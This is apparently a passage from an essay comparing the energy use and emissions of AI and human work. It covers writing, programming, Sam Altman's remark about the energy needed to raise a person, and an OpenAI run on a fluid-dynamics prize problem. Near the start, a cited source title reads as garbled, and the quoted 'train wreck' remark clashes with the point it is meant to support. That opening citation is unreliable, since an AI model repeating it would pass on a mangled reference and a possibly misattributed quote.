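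Tomlinson defends comparing AI with a human collaborator. In UC Irvine's *hope skepticism using generative ai for scholarly work* (2023), he says of AI, "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." The comparison with a collaborator is fair when someone would otherwise have hired one. But many people ask a chatbot for things they would otherwise have done without, and then there is no energy from human work to subtract from the AI's.

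Another objection is that AI may increase output instead of replacing work. Suppose AI uses 1/44 of the energy a person uses to write a page. If the person's energy use disappeared, AI could write 44 pages for each one it replaced before energy use returned to its old level. But if the person's energy use continues, even the first AI page adds to the total. Both research teams acknowledge that cheaper writing could lead to much more of it.

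*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) examines the whole economy by adding AI to DICE, a model that links economic growth to global warming. It projects that AI will raise total emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. The projection depends on uncertain assumptions, including how quickly AI's carbon intensity falls, but unlike a comparison of single pages, it accounts for growth in output.

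### Programming

Results for programming are less favourable to AI. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026), a paper on software design diagrams, cites its author's earlier research, which found that language models probably emit about ten times as much CO2 as manual development on comparable tasks. The paper adds that current tools for estimating emissions are very limited, especially for dividing training emissions among queries.

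This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on writing, because programming with AI can take many attempts and a lot of context. The result also depends as much on what is counted for the person as on the task. In Tomlinson's example, the American writer accounts for 1,400 grams and the laptop for only 27, so counting just the laptop would cut the human figure by a factor of about 50, enough to turn a large advantage for AI into a disadvantage.

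An agent can also use more electricity than the laptop a person would use to do the same work. Hausfather estimates that his coding agent used about 150 watt-hours per prompt, as much as a 75-watt laptop uses in two hours. If a prompt saves him less than two hours of laptop use, it uses more electricity than it saves.

A comparison of software written by AI and by people should also count the energy the program uses when it runs. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compared code from 20 language models with human-written solutions to the same problems. The human solutions were about 1.17 times as energy-efficient as code from the best model, and the gap could be much larger for some kinds of algorithm. Suppose the human version of a program uses 1 watt-hour per run and the AI version uses 1.17. If using AI saved 100 watt-hours in writing the program, the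 extra energy used to run it would cancel that saving after about 590 runs.

### Altman on raising a person

Sam Altman made a different comparison at an Indian Express event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Asked about the energy needed to train large models, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). He mentioned 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports that the question was about the energy used by each ChatGPT query.

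At 100 watts, a person uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours of food energy in 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which equals the food energy of about 17,700 people up to the age of 20. If the comparison instead counts each person's full share of American energy use, and the fuel needed to generate the training electricity, the number falls to about 440 people.

Altman is right that comparing a model's entire training with the few minutes a person spends on one answer would be unfair, because the person also had to learn how to answer. An analyst who includes the model's training should also include the person's education, and divide each by the work it makes possible. 17.5 MWh of food spread over 80,000 working hours comes to about 0.22 kWh per hour. Adding this would roughly triple the mathematician's figure at the narrowest boundary. Ren and colleagues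 left education out and didn't count training separately. Tomlinson and colleagues included the model's training but not the writer's education, which made their comparison less favorable to AI.

The remark drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. The strongest objection to it as an energy argument is that people don't raise children to get questions answered. Using a chatbot wouldn't save the 17.5 MWh in a person's first 20 years of food, because the child would grow up anyway. A company, however, can avoid using the energy for training by deciding not to train a model.

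### Decades of mathematics

According to a summary by LaLIST, a French scientific information service, Victor Charpenay estimated the run's emissions at 1,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. He compared the run's environmental impact with decades of collective work by thousands of researchers on the same problems.

The outcome again depends on what is counted. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians had each spent 5% of their time on the problem for 20 years, or 1,000 years of work in total. At 14.1 tonnes a year, Ren's figure for an average American, their total would be about 14,000 tonnes. Counting only the office and travel from the earlier example, at perhaps 3 tonnes a year, would give about 3,000 tonnes. Both totals are higher than Charpenay's estimate for the run. But the mathematicians also taught students and proved other theorems, and they didn't solve the prize problem, so they and the run didn't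 produce the same result.

The AI's proof also relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. By 2023, they had used this strategy on a version of the Euler equations, but the force pushing the fluid lacked the smoothness that the prize problem requires. OpenAI's agents found a way to make the force smooth for Navier–Stokes.

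The earlier human work was therefore an input to the run as well as something to compare it with. If that work took the two men a combined ten years of full-time work, their share at the widest boundary would be about 200 MWh of primary energy, compared with 325 MWh for the run's 130 MWh of electricity. Anyone who adds these 200 MWh to the AI's total should also add them to the total for people finishing the proof without AI, because they would have built on the same work. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change which is lower.

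That comparison depends on how much work remained on the proof. Suppose Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could have finished it in two more years of full-time work, or 8,000 hours between them. They would have used 0.8 MWh at the narrowest boundary, 40 MWh with office and travel, and about 80 MWh with their share of national energy use, all less than the run's 130 MWh. If the proof had needed another 500 years of combined work by many people, the figures would be 100, 5,000 and about 10,000 MWh, and the run would have used less energy than they did at the two wider boundaries.

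The realistic alternative to OpenAI's run may have been people working with AI rather than without it. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with help from several AI models, already had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August, and they might have gone on to Navier–Stokes. Even with an exact meter reading from OpenAI, we couldn't tell whether the run saved energy, because we don't know how long they or anyone else would have needed.
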